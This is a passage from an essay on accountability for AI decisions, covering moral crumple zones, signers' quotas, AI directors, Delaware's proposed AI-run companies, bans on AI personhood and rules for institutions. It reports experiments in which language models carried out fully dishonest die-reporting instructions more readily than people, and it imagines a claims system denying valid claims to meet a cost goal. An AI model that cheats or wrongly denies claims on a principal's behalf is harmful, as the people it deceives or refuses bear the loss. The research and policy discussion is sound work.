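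One reply is that people can answer for a policy without predicting each decision. If the grant-making foundation knows that its system gets 5% of cases wrong, it can expect some mistakes in every batch, even though it can't tell which decisions they will be. If it uses the system anyway, it is fair for the board to answer for that choice. This reply is less convincing when the system fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

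Another reply, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), distinguishes gaps in blame, in people's ability to explain their actions to one another, in officials' accountability to the public, and in the sense of duty that leads people to prevent harm. Better records and clearer roles can narrow the last three even if nobody deserves blame.

Legislatures can also close the gap in compensation. Employers already pay for wrongs that employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, and a similar rule could cover AI systems. The gap in blame would remain. A careless employee is at fault for the harm they cause, but perhaps nobody is at fault when a carefully tested AI system causes harm. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, warns that people who want to punish somebody may then settle on a scapegoat.

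### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) wrote that when an automated system fails, the most likely scapegoat is a person who had limited control over it. She called this a *moral crumple zone*. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

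One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, so they were unprepared to take over.

The person in the crumple zone may be partly at fault. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although its software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. The objection is that the blame was divided wrongly, even if the driver deserved some of it.

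Someone who must sign 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, 20 of those decisions are mistakes. A signer who catches 30% of them still approves 14 bad decisions a day, or about 3,000 in a working year. When one of these becomes a scandal, the employer can show that the signer approved it.

The signer should be judged by what a careful person could have done in the same job. If a proper reading takes ten minutes, a careful person can read 48 files in an eight-hour day. With a quota of 400, the signer can answer for those 48, and whoever set the quota should answer for the errors in the other 352.

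Utah's agreement with Doctronic has nearly the opposite fault. It protects doctors who only lend their names to renewals from being unfairly blamed, but a patient who sees a doctor's name on the label may assume that doctor will answer for the prescription.

### What people ask machines to do

Blame can fall too heavily on the person who signs and may fall too lightly on the person who gives the instructions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports 13 experiments on this problem with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, a participant sees a die roll and reports the number. Higher reported numbers pay more, so someone who rolls a two earns more by lying and reporting a six.

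Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and gave it instructions in one of three forms. They could write rules stating which number to report for each roll, choose honest or dishonest examples for the machine to learn from, or set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they gave an AI system explicit rules for reporting them. When people only had to set the system a goal, fewer than 20% were fully honest. Someone who sets the goal by turning a dial towards profit can benefit from a lie without spelling it out. The effect appeared whether people chose to delegate or had to.

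In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to, but the models were much more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicitly forbidding cheating in that specific task made the models comply less often, though usually not to zero. The models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also smaller than at work, where a manager who cheats risks their career.

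Even so, the results suggest that institutions should hold managers responsible for the goals they set. If a manager tells a claims system to cut spending by 10%, denying valid claims may be the easiest way to succeed, even though the manager never ordered it. A human claims officer might object or resign, but this check weakens if the system simply complies. If wrongful denials were foreseeable, the manager should answer for them much as if they had ordered them. Requiring managers to state what the system must not do would also remove some of the vagueness that makes people comfortable with cheating.

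### Making the AI itself answerable

Some lawyers would rather give the AI system duties of its own. *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway, 2026) reviews the most developed version of this proposal, Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024). A *fiduciary* is someone with a legal duty to act in another's interest. Li would let AI systems serve as independent directors, always in a minority, with voting rights and term limits. Shareholders could sue an AI director that failed in its duties. This would go well beyond VITAL's role at Deep Knowledge Ventures. Bell writes that VITAL had only observer rights, despite reports that it voted.

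Heminway is unconvinced and thinks many questions remain unanswered, including what a shareholder would gain by suing. A court could declare that the system had acted carelessly and remove it from the board, which would help explain and correct what went wrong. But the system has no money, so any damages would have to come from its vendor, its insurer or the company itself, and whichever of them paid would have the reason to be careful.

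The American law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way for software to acquire money. Someone sets up a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a program determines, and then withdraws, leaving the company with no human members. The program would control a legal person that could own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, though it would not be a legal person itself. Many American states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern suggested that two such companies could avoid this by owning each other, though critics doubt that courts would tolerate the arrangement.

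Delaware is considering a more cautious version, a proposed artificial intelligence company (AIC) in which an AI agent would replace the human manager but one human or corporate member would remain. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) presented the plan in an opinion article in July. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, and Nay founded Norm Ai, the company working with the state on the plan. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the public case for the plan comes from the official who would run it and the founder of the firm building it.

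According to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, the member would have to provide the AIC with adequate capital. A member who failed to do so, or who used the AIC for fraud, would lose limited liability. A committee that includes the state's attorney general and chief justice would supervise the trial. In October, the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee requested documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Delaware was still considering the law in mid-November (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

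How well an AIC could answer for its mistakes would depend mostly on its capital. Suppose one has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of $10 million, and a safety measure costing $20,000 a year would remove the danger. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the measure is worth buying. But if the AIC holds only $500,000 and the member has nothing else at stake, the member's expected loss is $5,000 a year, and the member does better financially by skipping the measure. The member has a financial reason to buy it only if the AIC's capital exceeds $2 million.

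This partly answers the objection that an AI system has nothing to lose, since an AIC could lose its capital to its victims. But the threat of that loss would influence the member who supplied the money, and there is no obvious reason it would influence the AI agent. Legal personality for AI can therefore help compensate victims if the law requires enough capital or insurance. With too little capital, it mainly protects the people behind the system.

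### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a person. Utah was still able to let software renew prescriptions, because a system can exercise a decision right without being a legal person.

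Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager. People and organisations such as the systems' owners, users and developers would be responsible for the harm they cause. The bill would prevent a board appointment like SKAI's, but a human director could still adopt every recommendation a system made.

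Delaware has restricted AI in medicine while considering AI-run companies. Since April 2026, a nonhuman entity may not hold a licence there as a nurse, physician or physician assistant, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Under the text approved by the Delaware General Assembly (2026), an AI agent also may not use the title "Doctor". The two policies are compatible because a medical licence is also a sign to patients that they can trust its holder, whereas a company's name is not a sign of trustworthiness.

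Bans on AI personhood stop a company from arguing, as Air Canada seemed to, that its software is responsible for itself. The bans alone don't determine whether the vendor, the institution or the employee should explain a decision or pay compensation for it, so an institution has to settle that in its own rules.

### Rules an institution could adopt

The foundation could begin by naming one person who answers for the whole grant system. That person needs the power to reduce the number of files, pay for audits and pause the system, and should be liable only for what those powers could have prevented. British financial regulation offers a precedent by requiring banks to assign important areas of their business to named senior managers. The regulator can penalise a manager for a breach in their area if the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

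The named person also needs a log of the system's decisions and of any human changes to them. A good test for board minutes, suggested in *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026), is whether a stranger could tell the AI's analysis from the directors' own reasoning. Neely also cites *Rogers v McDonald's Australia*, a class action in which the Federal Court considered using AI to manage the litigation. The court required traceability, testability, confidentiality and human supervision.

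An institution's logs can be used against it, as Drebber and O'Connor's text messages and ChatGPT plan were used against them, so a cautious lawyer might advise keeping fewer records. *Moffatt* suggests a way to counter this. Air Canada produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and Rivers inferred that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline. Courts and appeal panels could likewise infer that a missing log would not have helped the institution that failed to keep it.

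People affected by a decision should receive its main reason and the name of someone who can change it. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. People should also be able to correct the facts used in the decision. Justice Lee makes a similar point about courts in a lecture on AI, *All the Right Notes* (2026). He would like courts to use AI to organise the arguments of people without lawyers, provided that the original material stays available, the person can correct the summary, and the system does not silently drop an argument because it looks weak.

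An appeal should go to a person who had no part in the decision and whose pay does not depend on upholding it. Some applicants might accept a faster appeal to another AI system. Lee opposes this for courts, even if both sides consent, because he thinks some parts of judging must remain human when the state exercises its power. His argument applies less strongly to a private foundation, whose applicants can seek money elsewhere. Even there, a second copy of the same model would probably repeat the first one's mistakes.

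When an appeal succeeds, the foundation should also look for similar cases, because many wrongly rejected applicants never appeal. If the system misread one charity's registration form, it may have misread others. A log of the reason for each rejection would let the foundation quickly find those charities and reopen their files.
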